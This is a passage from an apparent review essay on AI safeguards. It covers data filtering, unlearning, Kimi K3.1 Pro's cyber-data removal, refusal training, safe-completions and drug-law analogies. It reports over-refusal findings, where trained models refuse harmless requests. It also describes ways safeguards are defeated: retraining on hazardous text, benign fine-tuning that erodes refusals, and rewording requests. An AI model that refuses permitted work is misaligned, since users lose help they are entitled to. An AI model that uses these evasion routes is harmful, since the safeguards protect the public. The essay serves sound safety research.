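The researchers used two stricter versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on these questions, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is applied after training and scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The other version had 1,076 questions and scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance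 on this version. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general knowledge outside biology.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous literature for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the whole attack much better, lasting more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

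The attack still used little compute, about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A determined group could use far more of both, so the experiment shows that teaching the missing biology is slow, but not that it is impossible.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because unrelated text can expose knowledge a model already has but cannot add what was filtered out of its training.

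O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false versions of the hazardous documents to the final phase of training. This had no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

### When the prompt contains the answer

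The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

| Test or attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
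| Each answer scored separately | Chance level | Slightly less effective |
| Multiple choice | Partly effective | More effective |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No effect on the safeguard | Safeguard quickly lost |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Strong resistance | Much weaker resistance |
| Abstract in the prompt | No protection | Protection |
| Abstract in the prompt, after fine-tuning | No protection | No protection |

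Combining the two methods covered more of these attacks than either did alone, but it did not stop the last one.

O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the person needs help understanding the paper, as in Bogen and colleagues' example of a user who has a recipe but cannot follow one of its steps. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the same weakness by giving only trusted biologists access to a database of the withheld papers.

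### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter keeps or discards whole documents, but banned material often appears in only a few sentences of an otherwise harmless one. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents, for example. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve.

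The pretraining experiments used two versions. Loss masking lets the model read the flagged tokens as context but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a slowdown. They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times when they removed tokens and about 30 times when they removed whole documents.

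The slowdown grew with the size of the model. Suppose the loss on medical text falls as a power of the computing power C, in proportion to C^(−b) without filtering and to C^(−b′) with it, where b′ is smaller than b. Setting the two losses equal gives

Slowdown = k × C^(1 − b′/b)

where k is a constant. If b′ is half of b, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing power makes the slowdown ten times larger. Filtered models still improve at medicine as they grow, but they fall further and further behind unfiltered ones.

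The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' free-form answers to common health questions about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Even so, the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical requests better than the unfiltered model did.

Filtering out medical content left models' knowledge of biology largely intact. Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. The largest models showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Medicine and biology overlap heavily, so this is encouraging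 for developers who want to remove a dangerous subject and keep a useful, closely related one.

### Hazardous text with the wrong label

Every filter makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of hazardous documents. If a training set contained a million hazardous documents, a classifier with these rates would miss 20,000 and discard about 1.2 million harmless ones. The missed documents could matter more in larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something.

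Shilov and colleagues' alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), lets the model learn the banned material but confines it to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Before training, the developer reserves some weights for the banned subject. What happens next depends on the label of each training example:

| Label | Intervention | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Cancel any change to the ordinary weights | Reserved weights only |
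| Permitted | Switch off the reserved weights | Ordinary weights only |
| Uncertain or missing | None | Both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model keeps most of its other knowledge because permitted examples trained the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones.

This also helps with banned examples that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the banned subject, unlabelled examples of it mostly change those weights too, so deleting the weights removes much of what the model learned from those examples. An example that a filter misses trains the whole model, so its effect can't be removed in the same way.

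Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the banned subject. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few stories, while SGTM's performance declined more slowly. SGTM did slightly more damage to the model's English than filtering did. Leakage into the ordinary weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

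A second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either of two filters, one that deleted biology articles and a stricter one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

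When the researchers then retrained these models on biology, the SGTM model and the model trained with the strict filter each needed 92 million tokens to match an ordinary model. The model trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. SGTM therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering does, even though the SGTM model has seen the banned articles.

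### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The evidence from a deployed model is less favourable. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights by early November. Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept general programming, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

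*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the removal. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training. It traced the rise to security content in the general data for mid-training, a phase that follows pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. The company then removed security data from both.

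Moonshot then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual defences switched on.

The released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

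The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about 48 of the 57 percentage points that the unrestricted version had gained over K3. Percentage points can understate differences close to 100%, so log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a useful check. The removal cancelled 27% of the gain measured in log-odds, compared with 17% in percentage points.

Outside tests also point to a large improvement since K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1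 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack). Neither model completed the hardest range. The institute did not test a version trained with the banned material left in, so its results show that the released model is good at hacking but not how much the removal achieved.

### Facts that stay out and skills that return

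Kimi and the filtered biology models may differ because filtering can keep arbitrary facts out of a model, but not a skill that the model can build from permitted skills. Nobody can work out from general biology which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment. But an exploit is a program, and writing one takes knowledge of memory, operating systems and debugging, which a good programming assistant needs anyway.

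Let Y be the hazardous ability, X the deleted text and Z the rest of the training data. The hypothesis is that the residual information, I(Y;X|Z), is large for the mutations and small for the exploit. This division only roughly matches the one between facts and skills. Speaking Spanish is a skill, but a model cannot learn it from English stories, so a complete filter should keep it out.

In medicine, the filtered models scored around chance on questions from the US licensing exam, even though these questions describe patients and require reasoning as well as memory. Clinical reasoning may depend on so many arbitrary facts, such as doses and side effects, that models cannot do it without them. Or the models may have been too small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model, and might reconstruct things that a small model cannot.

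The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a related distinction between broad domains, where filtering seems to work better, and narrow behaviours. This fits the results for biology and medicine, but it only partly supports the hypothesis, because hacking is also a broad domain.

Kimi is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than its scores suggest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal apparently came after pretraining. The model may therefore have learned a great deal about hacking from K3's original data. In that case, it kept some of the skill rather than regaining it.

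The tests also differ. In Moonshot's test, the model was given the source code and a hint, which makes it closer to O'Brien and colleagues' questions with the abstract in the prompt than to a test of memory. Filtered biology models also did well when the prompt contained the information they needed. None of the filtering experiments included large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which gives a model a lot of practice at finding and fixing faults in code.

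In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train two large models from scratch, one on all the data and one without any security material, then give both the same reinforcement learning on permitted programming tasks. They could test each model on arbitrary security facts, such as which version of a program contained a particular flaw, and on writing exploits. If the hypothesis is right, the filtered model would be unable to give the version numbers but would write exploits almost as well as the other.

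If the filtered model could do neither, the hypothesis would be wrong about skills, at least for hacking, and much of Kimi's 81% would probably come from its unfiltered pretraining. If the model could state the version numbers despite a thorough filter, the hypothesis would be wrong about facts. Researchers could also train models on less and less of the permitted material about memory and operating systems. If a model builds exploits from ordinary programming skills, its exploits should get worse as those skills do.

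## Refusal training compared with training on the content of the answer

A developer who cannot keep a hazardous skill out of a model can still train the model not to share it. Refusal training teaches the model which requests to decline. A newer method instead bases the reward on how much dangerous detail the answer contains, so two answers to the same request can receive very different rewards.

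### What refusal training rewards

In a common form of refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as

Loss = α × Loss(refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × Loss(answers to harmless requests)

The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on refusing. The only correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, so the model learns to judge the request, and training never compares a vague answer with a detailed one.

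This objective doesn't identify which words make a request harmful. A request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials is also a request for help making a video, and the model may learn to associate that with refusal too. Xue and colleagues call such harmless wording a refusal trigger. To test for triggers, they removed the harmful parts of the training requests and reworded what was left in three steps, each further from the original. They took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it to refuse. Before training, it refused 4% of the harmless rewrites closest to the training requests and 2% of the most distant ones. Afterwards, it refused 71% and 45%.

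Adding a large amount of ordinary harmless data did not stop the model from refusing harmless requests. When the harmless half of the training set was Alpaca, a widely used collection of general instructions, the trained model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones, and refusals of maths problems fell to 1%. But the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse in one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%.

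### How far the likeness to a technique ban goes

Refusal training resembles a technique-based prohibition because it depends on how a request looks, and the same information can be requested in other words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model. The model answered a technical question about igniting fireworks in full when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

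*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence on wording in 12 models. Its 600 requests combined innocuous or alarming wording with a question whose answer would be harmless or harmful. The table shows the two kinds of mistake for six of the models.

| Model | Harmful questions answered when the wording was innocuous | Harmless questions refused when the wording was alarming |
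|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 69% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |

Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind generally made more of the other. This is the expected pattern if they all relied on much the same imperfect signal and differed mainly in how strong it had to be to trigger a refusal.

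A better signal should reduce both kinds of mistake. After fine-tuning on 4,000 examples that reason about the consequences of answering, Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 19% of harmful requests in one benchmark, down from 41%, and 71% of harmless but alarming requests in another, up from 66%. Little of this improvement can be credited to the reasoning, though, because training on safety examples with the reasoning removed gave nearly the same results, 19% and 69%.

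Refusal training differs from a ban in two ways. San Francisco's ordinance defines face recognition in a fixed text, whereas a model generalises from examples and may learn something closer to harmfulness itself than to a list of suspicious words. A model's refusals can also weaken or disappear after unrelated training, even when nobody is trying to get round them, whereas a face recognition ban does not lapse because police officers are trained in an unrelated subject.

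### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

This weakness has been known since *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Qi's next paper on the subject, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, so training can produce refusals by changing little more than the opening words.

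Safety training can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three models, measuring how strongly each method suppressed the text of unsafe answers. The staged method's average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as the standard method's between the 20th and 100th tokens.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can undo refusals. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca examples, either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

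| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 75% | 2% | 71% | 45% |
| The same, after about 10,000 extra refusal examples | 0% | 60% | 11% | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 64% | 5% | 58% | 9% |
| The same, after about 10,000 extra refusal examples | 0% | 68% | 3% | 58% | 17% |

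Thousands of extra refusal examples made both models perfectly safe on this test, but training all the weights on 100 harmless examples undid most of the benefit. That training also cut the original Llama model's score on MMLU, the exam-question benchmark, from 69% to 55%, so a customer who checked the model's general ability might have noticed that something was wrong.

Ten safety examples repaired the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, bringing the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In the Llama model with extra refusal training, starting each answer with an apology lowered the rate from 60% to 2% without any retraining. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch what is harmful, so it must have kept most of what it needed to recognise harmful requests.

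Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this directly on 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the training data. LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models, raising the share of harmful requests fulfilled by a median of 22 points. Training on school maths problems weakened refusals only in OLMo-2-13B, and training on medical exam questions did so in none of the models.

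For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation between the two kinds of request as

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation

and divided each fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's to get the share of the separation that remained. At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of it, including one that fulfilled 92% of harmful requests.

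The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. There, models with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the separation, compared with 87% in the other models. The gap between the two means had shrunk to about 53% of its original size, and the spread of scores had grown by about 30%. Together, these changes would reduce the separation to about 41% (0.53/1.30), which accounts for most of the loss. The separation at this position was smaller in models whose refusals had weakened more.

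Fine-tuning therefore seems to disrupt the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The model still contains the information that the request is harmful, just as it retains much of the knowledge that unlearning suppresses. In legal terms, this is closer to a failure of enforcement than to a badly drafted definition. But the harmful requests in this experiment came from standard safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from general instruction sets, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. The results do not show that a model recognises harm behind innocuous wording, and a probe can find information that the model does not use.

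Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always make a model less safe. Three studies of LoRA training on the same school maths problems found different effects on the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that the training substantially reduced safety, while Cao and colleagues found almost no change. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the model became safer on one benchmark and less safe on another.

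Vishnubhotla and colleagues, working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also found that automated judges can label incompetent answers as harmful. Training Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions raised its measured rate of harmful answers from 27% to 49%. But models trained this way often replied to safety questions with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. Models trained on Alpaca, which rarely causes this problem, complied with some requests without giving answers the judge considered harmful, so a count of refusals would not identify all the safe answers.

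The problem also occurs in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio raised the rate of unsafe answers from single digits to as much as 87%, though the researchers selected that audio rather than sampling it at random.

### Rewarding the answer

OpenAI introduced its alternative, safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, in which one reward model scores how well the final answer complies with OpenAI's content policy and another scores how much it helps the user. The reward is the product

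r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

Some hypothetical scores show how this works for a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
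| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More specific guidance that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If the reward were the average of the two scores, the complete instructions would earn 0.5, almost as much as the bare refusal. When the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation, but it can still make up for a slight one, as the last row shows. Safety is therefore an absolute constraint only if the safety model scores even small violations severely.

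OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, changing the test from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer "would materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This brings the rule much closer to an outcome-based prohibition, but the user's intent still matters because the model must refuse anyone who clearly states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The rule also relies on a grader's prediction of harm, since nobody observes what the user does with the answer.

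### OpenAI's comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair, which resembled o4-mini, differed only in the method of safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. Automated graders labelled each answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

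| Type of request | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use (unclear intent) | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

The controlled comparison between the safe-completion model and the refusal-trained model gives the better evidence about the method. Safe-completion training improved safety mainly on dual-use requests, where refusal training should be weakest because the user's intent is unclear from the wording. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one.

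The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because a model can raise its score by refusing more informatively. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2, and useful alternatives 3. More informative refusals may be worthwhile, but a higher score does not mean that malicious users got more of what they wanted.

When the safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less dangerous. In a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A rule that only distinguishes compliance from refusal doesn't train the model to make its mistaken answers less detailed. The new reward does, because it deducts fewer points for less serious violations. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model's failures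 were also milder. The pair's two models were about equally safe on the biological prompts, but the safe-completion model's safe answers were about half a point more helpful.

Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the graders. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

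Yuan and colleagues did not test whether these gains survive fine-tuning. Safe-completions might hold up better than refusals because the training shapes the whole answer, but a model must still detect when to withhold detail, and fine-tuning on harmless data could disrupt that too. Applying Guo and colleagues' test to the controlled pair would be a good way to find out.

### Outside tests and current practice

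The most relevant outside test suggests that safe completion remains difficult. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models from several companies on 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. It scored each answer by multiplying safety by helpfulness, much as OpenAI's reward does. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56 out of 1, and the average across all models was 0.42. On safety alone, GPT-5.4's average was similar to that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe on all three versions of a task.

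Small changes in wording still affected whether models answered safely. Uppaal and colleagues tried five phrasings of each dual-use request. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%, while in 25% the safety of the answer depended on the phrasing. GPT-5.4 also had trouble carrying out the policy. After it had given unsafe detail, it was shown only the request and asked how to respond, and it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

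General answers were often unsafe too. Graders judged 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task. Models may give general answers to the riskiest questions, so these figures do not prove that generality makes answers worse. They do cast doubt on whether leaving out the steps is enough, because an overview can still reveal a weak point or explain why a method works. The graders were also imperfect, and their ratings of dual-use answers differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a four-level harm scale.

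*OpenSafeIntent* and OpenAI's reward models both evaluate one answer at a time. Checks of this kind cannot rule out that someone will combine individually acceptable answers into a harmful result.

Safe completion seems to have been even rarer in models that handle images. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of any family tested, at 7.9%. Some smaller models did relatively well on the original inputs but much worse when the inputs were changed slightly.

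OpenAI has kept refusals alongside the newer method. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists categories of instruction that "require refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic had taken a similar approach by February 2025. According to Yuan and colleagues, its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, but without an explicit score that combines the two.

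Other researchers are trying to improve refusal training rather than replace it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still separates requests the model should answer from those it should refuse, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that many companies and academic groups train models to reason about whether a request is malicious. Its method gives the reasoning and the final answer different rewards, so the model can finish reasoning about a risky request as long as its answer is safe. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than the open models of similar size it was compared with.

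## Case histories of fields that used both kinds of rule

Drug law, chemical disarmament and vehicle emissions law have each combined several kinds of prohibition, some for decades. Different wordings are easier to compare within one field, because the purpose of the rules and the people subject to them stay roughly the same.

### Listing drugs one by one

A list of banned drugs is a technique-based prohibition. The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 names individual substances and covers some families that share a chemical structure. A chemist can slightly alter a listed molecule, keep its effect, and sell the new one legally until the government lists that too. In 2024, the British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) recommended controls on 15 more benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives. The ACMD's *Ethylbromazolam* (2026) reports that new ones kept appearing.

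International lists of controlled substances grow slowly. In 2025/6, countries reported 110 substances for the first time to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). At its March 2026 session, the UN commission that maintains the lists added three new psychoactive substances (NPS), according to UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026). National governments can act sooner, but they face the same backlog.

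*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) counted the drugs detected in people whose deaths were investigated by coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The table shows its figures for five synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same receptors as cannabis but are often much stronger. China, where most of these drugs were made, banned them in two stages.

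| Substance | Chinese ban | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 2018 | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 2021 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 2021 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 2021 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

In the year after China listed 5F-ADB, detections of it in deaths fell from 50 to 5, while detections of the next three substances rose from 4 to 49. These counts don't measure how many people used each drug, and a laboratory can find a new drug only if it knows to look for it. Still, this is an unusually clear example of near substitutes replacing a banned item.

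### Banning a family of molecules

A class-wide ban describes a structure that many molecules share. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* explains that a German law of 2016 treats a synthetic cannabinoid as four modules: a core, a linker, a linked group and a tail. If each module came in ten versions, a list would need 10,000 entries to cover every combination, but a class-wide ban would need to describe only 40 modules. A manufacturer can escape the class-wide ban by finding an eleventh version of any module.

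China adopted a class-wide ban on synthetic cannabinoids in 2021. Detections of these drugs in the British data fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022, the largest fall after any of the bans in the study. But those 14 already included two substances that the Chinese ban did not cover, one with no tail and one with a different linker. Other manufacturers changed the core. *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)* describes a new group, the OXIZIDs, that appeared after China banned seven core structures.

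Fentanyl, a powerful opioid, followed a similar course. China began listing fentanyl and its relatives in 1996, according to *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl*, and banned the whole class in May 2019. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that customs seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from more than 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019. Some of that fall may have come before the ban. Chinese companies also continued to supply the ingredients, which criminal groups elsewhere could use to make the drug.

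Nitazenes, which are opioids with a different core structure, replaced fentanyl-type drugs. According to *Nitazenes*, a Swiss company first made them in the late 1950s while looking for painkillers. None became an approved medicine, but the recipe had been in the scientific literature for 60 years when the first nitazene to spread widely as a street drug appeared in 2019. UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026) counts 34 since then, in at least 37 countries. On the map of options used to explain the nearest unblocked strategy, this is a move to the second hill, because nitazenes are far from fentanyl in structure but do the same job.

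*Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links the rise of nitazenes and other new opioids to the American and Chinese class-wide bans on fentanyls. Rock and colleagues also mention a shortage of Afghan heroin, so the bans are probably only part of the explanation.

China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and another group of opioids, the orphines, then became more common. Colombo Plan's health alert *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) describes this as orphines simply replacing nitazenes. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), thinks the ban may explain part of the increase. This caution is justified, because UNODC (2026) reports that cychlorphine, the most commonly reported orphine, had been spreading since 2024, a year before the ban. By May 2026, countries had reported cychlorphine in 78 fatal overdoses.

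Each change of drug also means that some tests for the old drug miss the new one. Drug users can check a powder with paper test strips, but fentanyl and nitazene strips do not detect orphines, and nitazene strips miss some nitazenes.

A class definition can be both too narrow and too broad. ACMD (2023) noted that one nitazene already found in the UK would fall outside the definition it had proposed, and ACMD (2025) dealt with more nitazenes that fell outside the definition the government had adopted. In a later report on orphines, ACMD warned that a careless definition could cover related molecules of pharmaceutical interest, a family that includes the antipsychotics benperidol and droperidol. The government's temporary order of June 2026 followed ACMD's advice to name seven orphines instead of using two class definitions (UK government, 2026).

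A technique-based ban on drugs needs a complete list, and defining drugs by class only makes the list longer. Neither a list nor a class definition can cover every molecule that activates an opioid receptor, because nobody knows them all.

### Banning the effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines banned substances by function rather than chemical structure. It prohibits the production, import and supply of any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by "stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". It therefore covered orphines before any British official had heard of them. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines are exempt, as are drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

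The government wanted to end the "cat and mouse" game with manufacturers and close the shops, known as head shops, that openly sold "legal highs". It achieved the second aim. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), 31 head shops closed within six months and another 332 retailers stopped selling the drugs. Most British websites that sold the drugs closed or removed them before the Act took effect. Earlier campaigns under consumer protection law deserve some of the credit, because they had already ended most open sales in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

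Use of the drugs fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took them. It did not fall significantly among children under 16, and in prisons it stayed high or rose. Street dealers became the main source, particularly for synthetic cannabinoids. The drugs also became stronger, although this was happening in other countries too. New substances continued to appear. The Home Office suggested that manufacturers still had a reason to avoid the 1971 Act, which carried heavier penalties, and the laws of other countries.

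Deaths in England and Wales involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, according to The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?*, but they rose significantly in Scotland. The Psychoactive Substances Act applied to the whole UK at once, so the Home Office had no comparison group and could not be sure what would have happened without it.

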